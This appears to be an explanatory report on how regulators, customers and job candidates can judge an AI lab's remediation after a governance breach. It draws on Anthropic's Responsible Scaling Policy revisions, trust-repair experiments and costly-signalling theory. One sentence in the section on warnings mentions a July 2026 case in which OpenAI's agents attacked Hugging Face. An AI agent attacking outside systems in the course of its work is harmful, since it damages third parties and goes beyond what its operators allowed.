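# How outsiders should judge an AI lab's remediation after a governance breach

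## What a governance breach is and what counts as remediation

A governance breach occurs when an organisation's leaders fail to keep a rule, promise or duty that its own governance was supposed to enforce. This report is about breaches at AI labs, meaning companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now cover some of these companies' safety obligations to the public, but much of the rest depends on rules that the labs wrote for themselves and can change.

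Remediation is everything an organisation does after a breach to stop it, disclose it, repair the harm and prevent a repeat. An outsider is anyone who must judge the lab without inside access, such as a regulator, customer, investor, job candidate, journalist or citizen. Outsiders see the remediation but rarely the conduct that follows it, so a lab can win back their trust without becoming more trustworthy.

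### How AI labs govern themselves

At AI labs, as at other companies, a board of directors oversees the chief executive and answers for the largest decisions. Some labs add another body to hold the company to its stated mission. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group outside management, elects directors and advises on safety rules.

Most of those rules sit in a frontier safety policy, a lab's published rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide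 whether a risk assessment is good enough, then share the decision with the board and the Trust. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly account of those reports.

Outsiders mainly see documents. A system card accompanies a new model and reports how it performed in safety tests. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. Outside evaluators check some of this work. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a private version of one report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right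 to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. An evaluator can therefore disagree in public while the lab still controls some of the facts readers need to settle the disagreement.

### What sets a breach apart

Three other kinds of event resemble a governance breach. In a model failure, an AI system behaves in a way its developers did not intend, such as giving a user dangerous instructions. In a security incident, someone or something gains access without permission. Either can happen in a lab whose leaders followed every rule. In an openly announced policy change, the leaders alter a rule instead of failing to follow it. To call any of these a breach, an outsider has to name the rule or duty and show that it applied at the time and that the leaders did not meet it.

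Breaches can be small. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days past the three-month interval. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. They were still breaches, strictly speaking, because the rules were in force and the company did not fully meet them.

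### A promise revised before it applied

Anthropic's rewrite of the same policy in February 2026 is much harder to classify. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had made a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a stated capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. The policy fully described only the set then coming into use, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which covers misuse and theft by non-state attackers. It left the next level, ASL-4, largely undefined.

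Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The main differences are these:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Interim measures of equal strength; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Pause training of comparable models until security is adequate. Spelled out for ASL-3 only. | No general duty to stop. Anthropic will delay if it clearly leads with a highly capable model, or if all rivals at that level have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. |
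| Model able to do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels | Threshold removed |
| Model able to speed up AI progress dramatically | At minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers | That level of security becomes a recommendation to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections already running | Required | Kept |
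| Public plans and reports | Summaries of safety reports when a model comes out | Regular Risk Reports, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose an amendment, and the board could approve it after consulting the Trust. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 original had reserved this option for an "extreme emergency" and that Anthropic widened it in the second version. In 2026 Anthropic used its ordinary power of amendment and did not invoke the footnote.

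According to Anthropic, the old promise had not begun to bind. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level-researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Even a finding that the model had reached the threshold would have required a written safety case, not a pause.

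The party that made that finding had the most to lose from a different answer. According to Williams and Freund's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave as one reason for it that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when crossing it triggers very costly safeguards or even a pause. An outsider can accept that argument for the new policy, but it also weakens the evidence that the old one had not yet applied.

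*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The new threshold descends from the "dramatic acceleration" one in version 2.2, but Anthropic has reworded it more than once, so the filing does not prove that the old promise would now bind. It does suggest that the company gave up the promise months, not many years, before the promise might have constrained it.

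Anthropic (2026) described the change as an honest restructuring. It said that tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a line, that governments had moved slowly, and that the company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. It wrote that it could have defined the missing levels in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. It chose instead to restructure "before we reach these higher levels".

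Press accounts were blunter. Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN article, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, described the replacement as a nonbinding framework. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the institute's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, had understood the old pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop building tools it could not control.

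The most detailed criticism is about what people thought Anthropic had promised. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", while thanking the company for admitting it in advance. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and recalled Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy was a way for the company to bind itself in advance. The post also reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger later maintained that he had been talking about what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change.

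Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but held that the company should still answer for the broken promise. Williams and Freund take a milder view. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. But they agree that the company gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct that impression.

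By the definition above, Anthropic revised its written policy rather than breaching it. So far as anyone outside can tell, the company followed its own procedure, gave its reasons, and acted before the demanding parts applied. But if senior staff gave spoken assurances that the policy bound the company, and leaders knew this and did not correct them, then the company broke a promise. Habryka's account and the Hubinger exchange are fairly good evidence of what staff said, but weaker evidence of what the leadership authorised.

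For most practical purposes, whether an episode counts as a breach matters less than what it shows about how far to trust the lab's next promise. The changelog in the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four amendments to version 3.0 by 8 July 2026. Some tightened control, for example by letting the Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report. Another loosened it by requiring that fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. A lab that can amend its rules this easily will seldom break them, so an outsider who counts only breaches will overrate it. Still, a lab may keep even a weak promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company finished one non-binding goal, an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards, in October 2026, about three months early.

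### Warnings and late documents

Suppose an intruder exploits a weakness that engineers had described to their managers months before. The intrusion is a security incident, but whether there was also a governance breach depends on how the managers handled the warning. Anthropic's policy requires the company to investigate reports of noncompliance promptly and to correct any noncompliance it substantiates. Managers would breach that duty by ignoring such a report, even if no attack followed, but not by taking reasonable precautions that then failed.

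Large organisations receive more warnings than they can act on, and after an incident, hindsight makes the accurate one easy to find. An outsider should therefore ask how specific the warning was, whether it reached someone with the power to act, and what that person did next. These questions also apply to the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

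A late safety document is a breach if the lab had promised a date or tied publication to the model's release; otherwise it is only bad practice. Anthropic's current policy sets such deadlines. For example, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The seriousness of a delay depends on what people did in the meantime. An internal test that runs three days late affects almost nobody, but customers who build on a new model for a month without its system card are taking a risk they cannot assess. Anyone can check for lateness by comparing the promised and actual dates.

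### The four tasks of remediation

After a breach, a lab has to stop the conduct, disclose what happened, repair the harm to those affected, and prevent a repeat. Labs often do one or two of these and present that as full remediation.

Anthropic's 2024 self-review shows why each remediation task should be judged separately. The late evaluations were complete, so there was nothing left to stop. The company disclosed the lapses voluntarily and judged that there was little harm to repair. To prevent further lapses, it began tracking gaps in its testing methods, which should improve conduct. It also lengthened the evaluation interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. But a longer interval reduces the number of late evaluations even if no one works differently, so outsiders should give it little weight as a sign of reform.

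Labs mostly offer admissions, releases, audits and structural changes. Admissions accept responsibility and mainly serve disclosure. Releases free people from obligations the lab should not have imposed, such as a contract term that forbids former staff to criticise it. They stop a wrong and repair part of it. In an audit, an outsider examines what happened or monitors what happens next. Structural changes aim to prevent another breach by replacing leaders or changing the board's powers or decision-makers' incentives. A lab can do any one of these thoroughly and leave the other tasks undone, for example by apologising frankly while former employees are still barred from speaking.

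### Different outsiders, different decisions

An outsider needs more confidence that a lab has reformed for some decisions than for others. Let G be what the outsider gains by relying on a lab that has reformed, and L what the outsider loses by relying on one that has not, both compared with not relying on the lab. Relying on the lab makes sense only if the probability that it has reformed is greater than L / (L + G).

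A business customer often has only a modest amount to lose or gain, because it can divide its work between suppliers and leave within weeks. If L and G are about equal, the customer needs a little over 50% confidence. A job candidate has more to lose, because they can't split a job between two labs, and with a wrong choice they may lose years and a better offer elsewhere. If L is three times G, the required confidence rises to 75%. Such losses do occur: thezvi writes that people made major life decisions in the belief that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, though the two sides still dispute the basis for that belief.

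If a regulator ends its supervision of a lab too early, the loss falls on the public and could be many times the gain from ending it. If the loss is nineteen times the gain, the regulator needs to be 95% confident before it ends supervision. All these ratios are illustrations, and real ones are hard to estimate. The regulator needs far less confidence to open an inquiry, because a needless inquiry does much less harm than a missed breach. It may also have the power to demand internal documents, while the candidate and the customer usually have to rely on what the lab chooses to publish and what its current and former staff feel free to tell them.

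## What trust-repair research measures

Psychologists and management scholars have studied responses to breaches of trust for about four decades. Most have measured whether a response makes people trust the violator again, and few have set out to learn whether the violator then behaves better. Outsiders may therefore not be able to learn from this research which of a lab's responses to believe.

### Trust and trustworthiness

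Researchers usually define trust as a person's willingness to accept vulnerability because they expect another party to act well. Trustworthiness is how that other party will actually behave when it could gain by breaking its word. Either can change without the other. A lab might hire better communications staff and win back its customers while its managers go on overruling the safety team. Another might fix the fault quietly and still have a bad reputation for years.

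*How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, a review of the field by Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), defines trust repair as any increase in trust above its level just after the transgression, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. The definition does not consider the violator's later conduct, so a company that regained all the lost trust by lying would have achieved complete repair. Other outcomes in this literature are similar. Szanton (2025) notes that researchers credit apologies with restoring trust, winning forgiveness and making people willing to reconcile. These are all changes in the person who hears the apology.

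That focus makes sense for the researchers' usual audience. A manager who has lost employees' trust wants to know how to regain it, and distrust that outlasts its cause does damage. An outsider has a different problem, which is deciding whether to rely on a lab.

### Competence and integrity

One of the field's firmest results concerns the difference between competence violations, which people attribute to a lack of skill, and integrity violations, which they attribute to bad faith or bad values. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether the better response depends on which kind of violation people think occurred.

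In the first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter raised an allegation that the candidate had filed a tax return in her last job that understated a client's capital gains. Half the versions alleged that she hadn't known the tax code, and the other half that she had done it on purpose. The candidate then either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

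In a second experiment, 444 students also read, before rating the candidate, that the state accountancy board had investigated and found her guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, where higher means more trust.

| Alleged cause | Verdict | Her integrity, after apology | Her integrity, after denial | Willingness to hire, after apology | Willingness to hire, after denial |
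|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | None | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Intent | None | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Intent | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Ignorance | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Intent | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When there was no verdict, the candidate did better to apologise if she was accused of ignorance and to deny the accusation if it was of intent. The gap was large for accusations of intent, where her integrity rating was 4.39 after a denial and 2.73 after an apology. In a pilot with other students, the allegation of intent alone had cut that rating from 5.11 to 2.14.

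Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people interpret a single act. Even skilled people make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But most people believe an honest person would never deliberately file a false tax return, so they take one such act as strong evidence of dishonesty. An apology confirms that the act took place, which damages trust in the apologiser far more when the act was dishonest.

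After a guilty verdict, participants who had heard the job candidate deny intent were much less willing to hire her than those who had heard her apologise. Yet the two groups rated her integrity about the same, although the verdict had shown that the denial was a lie. Kim and colleagues call this leniency irrational and warn that the penalty for a false denial may be too small to deter people from making one.

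The experimenters decided at random which candidate apologised and which verdict followed, so the apology gave no information about guilt. It still changed the ratings. The candidate was an actor in a film, so there was no later conduct to measure.

The tax return was the same in every version, and only the explanation changed. A lab can also choose how to explain a breach. If it skips a safety test, it may say that staff misread the schedule, while a critic may say that managers knew and shipped the model anyway. The lab benefits from the first explanation whether or not it is true, so outsiders should try to settle the question from records of who knew what and when, and be somewhat cautious when the lab calls the breach a mistake.

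Later work complicates the advice to deny. In an experiment with 368 participants, an organisation responded to an ethical failure with an apology, an excuse or a refusal to accept blame. The apology raised trust because people found it more credible than the other responses, but it also lowered trust because it made the organisation look more responsible for the failure. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much people already know, since an apology adds little to how responsible the organisation looks when its responsibility is beyond dispute.

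Outsiders also talk to one another. *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups* (Kim, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern of apology and denial when groups judged the violator together. Groups were generally harder to win back than individuals, though less so when the response suited the kind of violation. Members changed their views more because of the arguments they heard than because of pressure to conform. The paper builds on a model of trust repair as a contest, in which the violator argues that it deserves trust, the people judging it argue that it does not, and the stronger case prevails. The model describes how opinions change, and it applies equally well when the stronger case is false.

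### Recovery after a lie

Asking people to rate a stranger on film is a weak test because the stranger has done them no harm. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people play seven rounds of a game for money. In each round, participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner chose how much to send back. The partner was fictional and was scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round, whatever the participant did. Participants saw the partner's choice even in rounds when they had kept their money.

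The conditions differed only in the messages participants received. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received false assurances that the partner would return $12. Before round three, the partner sent an apology, a promise to always return $9, both, or neither.

When the partner had not lied, the promise raised the share of people passing money in round three by 58 percentage points. This effect fell to 35 points in round four and 15 in round five, and by round six it was too small to distinguish from chance. By then everyone had seen the partner behave well several times, and people who had received no promise trusted almost as much as those who had. The apology alone had no significant effect on recovery.

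The researchers estimated that, among people who received no later message, a partner's lies lowered the long-run share willing to pass money by 37 points. They extrapolated that figure from a few rounds of good behaviour, so its exact size is uncertain. Lying also reduced the early benefit of the promise from 58 points to about 7.

The partner did start sharing fairly, but did so with every participant, whether or not they had received a promise. The promise greatly increased trust in round three without any difference in conduct to justify it. The lingering distrust of the liar was also mistaken, in the narrow sense that people who kept their $6 gave up the chance of $9, but it was not foolish given how short a record they had. Trust can be too high or too low, and an outsider who never forgives a lab will sometimes turn down a good supplier or employer.

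Schweitzer and colleagues offer several reasons why their apology failed when others had worked. Most participants in earlier studies had judged an imagined offence, while theirs had lost a chance at real money. The candidate in the hiring experiments had also promised, as part of her apology, that the incident would not happen again. Companies usually combine apologies with promises too, so when a corporate apology is well received, it is hard to tell whether people responded to the regret or to the commitment. Deeds seem to help more than either. *When talk is not cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002), another study of broken cooperation, found that apologies and simple explanations helped to a degree, but that substantive amends helped significantly more than explanations alone.

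### Monitoring, penalties and structural change

A company can do more than make statements by accepting inspections and agreeing to a penalty if it fails them. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) asked in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* whether it matters who proposes these measures.

In one experiment, Japanese students read a real newspaper report about a famous instrument maker recalling electric pianos that could give users a shock. They then read that the company had let academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory on demand, and had promised to close the factory if they found deception. The company did this voluntarily in one version and gave in to pressure from the government and consumer groups in the other. In both versions, the inspectors found nothing wrong and disbanded. Students rated the company's motives, such as honesty and care for consumers, at 3.81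 on a five-point scale when it had volunteered and 2.77 when it had been pressured. They also expected fewer future incidents when the company had volunteered.

The second experiment was about a fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. One group read an account that mentioned no monitoring. The averages are again out of five, and higher scores are more favourable to the company.

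| | Volunteered monitoring | Imposed monitoring | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's motives | 3.35 | 2.65 | 2.48 |
| Outlook for future incidents | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.01 |
| Willingness to eat there | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Students' rating of the company's motives returned almost to its level before the bad news when the company volunteered for monitoring, but hardly rose when the government imposed it. The students who thought better of the company still did not expect appreciably fewer incidents, and students were just as willing to eat there when the government had forced the inspections as when the company had offered them. Nakayachi and Watabe suggest that expectations did not differ because bird flu began outside the company's control, though they admit they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

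They then tested whether the effect extended to behaviour, using a money game with 44 students. The partner left a wallet and phone behind as a guarantee of coming back, either by choice or on the experimenter's orders. The experimenter then restarted the game without the guarantee. Participants handed over more money than before if the partner had offered the guarantee, and less if the experimenter had demanded it.

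The students were judging character, and a company that volunteers for monitoring does look better. But outsiders mostly need monitoring to protect them. A factory that will close if inspectors find deception has the same reason to be honest whoever wrote the rule, so the terms of an inspection deserve more attention than who suggested it. An offer may still be informative if an unreformed company would have had too much to lose by making it. However, Nakayachi and Watabe also advise companies to introduce monitoring before anyone demands it because trust recovers better that way, and a company can follow that advice solely for the sake of its reputation.

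*Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) shows the same confusion between protection and character. Its four experiments tested penance, in which the violator accepts a loss or punishment, and regulation, in which the violator accepts controls against a repeat. Some participants judged a fictional chief executive who had asked employees to take a pay cut and then broken a promise to give up dividends. Penance and regulation, like apologies, restored trust to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance. These signs counted for less after a lapse of integrity than after a lapse of competence.

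So people valued a control largely as a sign of the violator's remorse. But remorse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a control to be effective. After a breach at a lab, outsiders should therefore judge a new safety committee by whether it could have stopped that breach.

Structural change, such as new rules or reporting lines, seems to win trust in a slightly different way. Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2020), in *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, ran two experiments on voluntary repair through extensive apologies, compensation and structural change. After these efforts, victims thought the cause of the violation was less likely to persist. They then saw the violator as fairer and trusted it more. This is close to what outsiders need to judge, which is whether a breach will recur, but the model explains victims' expectations, which may be wrong.

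### Repair in whole organisations

Most of these experiments involve one violator, one victim and one response. Real breaches have many contributors and last for months. In 2009 Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, proposed a process for organisations with four stages:

1. **Immediate response.** Leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret and announce an investigation. They also stop anything that clearly still poses a risk.
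2. **Diagnosis.** The organisation traces the causes through its leadership, culture, strategy and procedures, and discloses what it finds.
3. **Reforming interventions.** It apologises and offers reparations if the diagnosis shows that it was responsible, and it changes whatever contributed to the failure.
4. **Evaluation.** It checks whether the reforms are working and corrects them.

Throughout these stages, trust repair relies on two mechanisms, which are constraining bad conduct (through controls, sanctions and removing bad incentives) and displaying good conduct (for example, by apologising and keeping new commitments). Gillespie and Dietz expect constraints to matter more after a failure of integrity, because a dishonest organisation can display honesty for a while. They also expect reforms to work only if the reforms are consistent with one another. For example, a code of ethics will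 change little while managers still earn bonuses for hitting targets by any means.

The stages are a useful checklist for outsiders. A lab that announces reforms before investigating the cause has probably skipped the diagnosis, and reforms that don't address the identified causes are unlikely to prevent a repeat. But Gillespie and Dietz present untested propositions, and they aim to explain what employees think of their employer. Most outsiders lack the colleagues and inside knowledge that employees can use to check the official story.

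Two of the propositions show that steps that support reform do not always help restore trust. Gillespie and Dietz hold that trust can recover without any evaluation, although evaluation is the stage most likely to reveal that the reforms have failed. They also accept that a frank diagnosis may damage trust further in the short term. A lab that cared only about its reputation would therefore have reason to skip the evaluation and soften the diagnosis. Gillespie and Dietz respond that concealment tends to do more harm, because some employees know the truth and will tell others. The risk of disclosure is a weaker deterrent when staff have reason to fear speaking publicly.

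Sharma and colleagues sort the trust-repair literature into three mechanisms. In the attributional mechanism, observers revise their view of what caused the violation and what it implies about the violator. The social equilibrium mechanism restores the parties' standing and the norms between them through acts such as apology and penance. The structural mechanism uses controls and incentives to discourage a repeat. Only the structural mechanism acts directly on the violator's options, so it is the most likely to change conduct even when the violator's attitude stays the same. Sharma and colleagues also caution researchers about how they measure repair, and ask them to study sequences of responses over time as well as isolated tactics. An outsider who watches a lab for several years is in effect observing such a sequence.

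### From restored trust to predicted reform

It is tempting to use this research to predict conduct, by an argument like this:

1. Responses of a certain kind restore trust.
2. People trust for good reasons.
3. So a response of that kind predicts reform.

The experiments support the first premise for some responses and some violations, and the second is plausible because it is often true. But the conclusion does not follow, because people can have good reasons for most of their trust and still be wrong about the part that a particular response adds. For example, the students who rated an exposed liar as highly as someone who had confessed were presumably sensible in most of their dealings.

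A response is evidence of reform only to the extent that reformed organisations give it more often than unreformed ones. Suppose that 80% of reformed labs apologise after a breach, and so do 80% of unreformed labs. An apology then doesn't change the chance that a lab has reformed, however many customers it brings back. If only 40% of unreformed labs apologised, an outsider who started out 50% confident that a lab had reformed could become about 67% confident after an apology. That is still below the 75% that the job candidate needed in the earlier example.

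Experiments with scripted violators cannot provide such percentages, because the researchers choose who apologises. Random assignment is the right way to learn how an apology affects the people who hear it, but it also removes any link between the apology and the apologiser's character.

The best reply is that observers may be picking up real cues. Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to apologise, and those who mean it may apologise sooner, be more specific or give up more to do it. Listeners have dealt with apologies all their lives and may have learned which of these features go with better behaviour. If so, the fact that experimenters fooled their participants does little to show that people cannot recognise sincere apologies elsewhere. Some results fit this view. In the seven-round game, people largely disregarded a promise from a partner who had lied to them. They also passed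 money less often in the final round, when the partner no longer had future rounds to protect.

Scripted experiments cannot refute this reply, because testing it requires violators who choose both what they say and what they do afterwards. *Predictable and predictive emotions* (2014) describes such an experiment. Participants made non-binding promises about how much of an investment they would return, then chose how much to send back. They could also send a message before an unexpected second game, which lets researchers compare what promise-breakers write with what they do next.

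Even if people read one another well in such games, the skill may not carry over to companies. People learn to judge apologies by seeing how friends and colleagues behave afterward. Customers of an AI lab seldom find out whether they were right to trust it, and lawyers and communications staff who know what readers respond to may have written its apology. The skill is more likely to carry over for someone who deals with the lab regularly and sees whether it keeps its word, such as an evaluator who tests each new model.

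## When a promise or a costly act is evidence of reform

Outsiders who cannot judge a lab's sincerity from its words can look at what the lab gives up through its actions and what those actions prevent. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in cases such as house sales, loans to monarchs and threats of war. Broadly, they hold that a promise is credible if the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it. An act is good evidence of honest intentions if a party that meant to cheat would not have found it worth doing.

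### How promises become credible

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Refusing to pay more is unconvincing, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain at $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price now costs the buyer more in total than the house is worth, so the buyer has good reason to refuse it and the seller can believe the refusal. Schelling described such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

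Unlike the buyer, who wants a better price, a lab that has broken a rule needs to reassure people. Schelling's example for this situation is a company's legal right to be sued, which he called "the power to make a promise" because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. By the same reasoning, a safety pledge in a customer's contract is worth more than the same words on a website if only the contract gives the customer grounds to sue.

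A promiser can also make its promise credible by posting a hostage, the economics term for something valuable that it forfeits if it breaks its word. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how hostages protect business relationships that depend on specialised, irreversible investments. A company that has rebuilt its software around one lab's model has made such an investment, and might reasonably ask the lab to put something at risk in return. According to *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, a hostage gives the promiser a reason to keep its word and can compensate the victim if it doesn't. It may also reveal the promiser's intentions, since anyone who expects to cheat also expects to lose what they posted.

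To deter a lab from breaking a promise, a bond held by an outside party must be large enough that the lab's expected loss exceeds what it would gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab would save $10 million by skipping a safety test it had promised. A $12 million bond would deter it if discovery were certain. If outsiders would discover the breach only half the time, the expected loss would be $6 million, and the bond would have to exceed $20 million.

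North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked how the English Crown persuaded people to lend to it. A ruler can build a record of responsible behaviour or accept rules that leave no room to break commitments. They had very seldom seen the first method last. A ruler who values future loans has a reason to repay today's, but a war that threatens the regime makes the future matter less to the ruler. A new source of money can also weaken the incentive, as when Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

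In 1604–5 the Crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lend. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast attribute the rise to lenders' greater confidence, and report that the government's later conduct justified that confidence. England was also at war for most of those years and needed the money, so the rise doesn't reflect credibility alone. But earlier kings had needed money just as badly, so need doesn't explain why lenders agreed.

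A lab's good record is least reliable when the lab thinks a rival is about to overtake it, much as a king's is in wartime. The escape clause in Anthropic's old policy, which a less careful rival could trigger, covered a similar situation. The English arrangement held because the people who stood to lose from a change had to approve it. A lab could copy this by giving a veto over changes to its safety rules to an outside body that would itself suffer if the rules weakened.

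### What makes an act hard to fake

A lab can also do something costly now in the hope that people will draw conclusions from it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when such conclusions are sound. In its example, some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell which is which. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it costs the less productive applicants twice as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises an applicant's pay by 1.

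Suppose qualifying costs the less productive applicants 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75. Only the more productive will qualify, so the employer's rule sorts everyone correctly. If qualifying cost the less productive applicants less than 1, everyone would qualify. If it cost them more than 2, it would cost the more productive ones more than 1, and nobody would qualify.

The same condition applies to a lab after a breach. Let B be what the lab gains if people believe it has reformed, such as returning customers or the end of an inquiry. Let C_R be the cost of some act to a reformed lab and C_U its cost to an unreformed one. The act separates the two kinds of lab when

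C_R < B < C_U.

Opening internal records to an auditor could be evidence of reform, because an unreformed lab would have more to lose by doing it. A reformed lab would lose staff time and perhaps be embarrassed, while an unreformed one would risk exposing misconduct it meant to continue. A $50 million donation to safety research costs either lab the same amount, so it may show only that the lab can afford it.

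The condition also assumes that both kinds of lab gain equally from being believed, which may be too generous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country that did plan to threaten them would gain more from their trust than a peaceful one, because trust would buy it time to become dominant. It would therefore accept any up-front sacrifice that a peaceful country would accept. A lab is in a similar position if it wants an inquiry to end so that it can go on profiting from a dangerous shortcut. An outsider then has to compare what each kind of lab would sacrifice with what it would gain from being believed, and an act that requires the same sacrifice from both will not show which kind a lab is.

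Spence's employer learns how productive people are after hiring them and can correct a mistaken rule. Outsiders lack this advantage because there are few AI labs to learn from, and they may never find out whether a particular lab reformed. Labs can also adapt to whatever outsiders reward. For instance, once investors expect an audit after every breach, an unreformed lab has good reason to look for a lenient auditor. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the questions of how easily someone could fake a signal and how its meaning shifts under perverse incentives.

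### Costs paid now and costs paid later

Costly acts also differ in when the cost falls and whether the lab can avoid it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to back up a threat or commitment. They can sink costs by paying for something at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) identifies four combinations of timing and avoidability. The table shows what each might look like at a lab.

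| | Lab pays whatever it does later | Cost depends on what the lab does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pays now** | Sunk cost: building a testing centre | Reducible cost: a deposit that the lab gets back if it keeps its promise |
| **Lab pays later** | Instalment cost: yearly fees for outside inspection | Tied hands: a fine if it breaks its promise |

Quek also ran experiments on how people judge these signals. All four kinds improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. Like most trust-repair studies, the experiments measured belief, not later conduct.

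Real acts often combine the four types. A testing centre, for example, costs money both to build and to run. Quek notes that a party may fail to pay later instalments, so a promise to pay them may need a separate commitment to back it. When a lab announces five years of funding for a safety team, it has not yet spent most of the money, and outsiders should ask what prevents it from cancelling the rest.

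Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (instalment costs) and work on models whose reasoning is easier to interpret (reducible costs). They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it fails to follow through. This definition fits a fine for breaking a promise better than it fits a testing facility, which costs the same whether or not the lab keeps its word.

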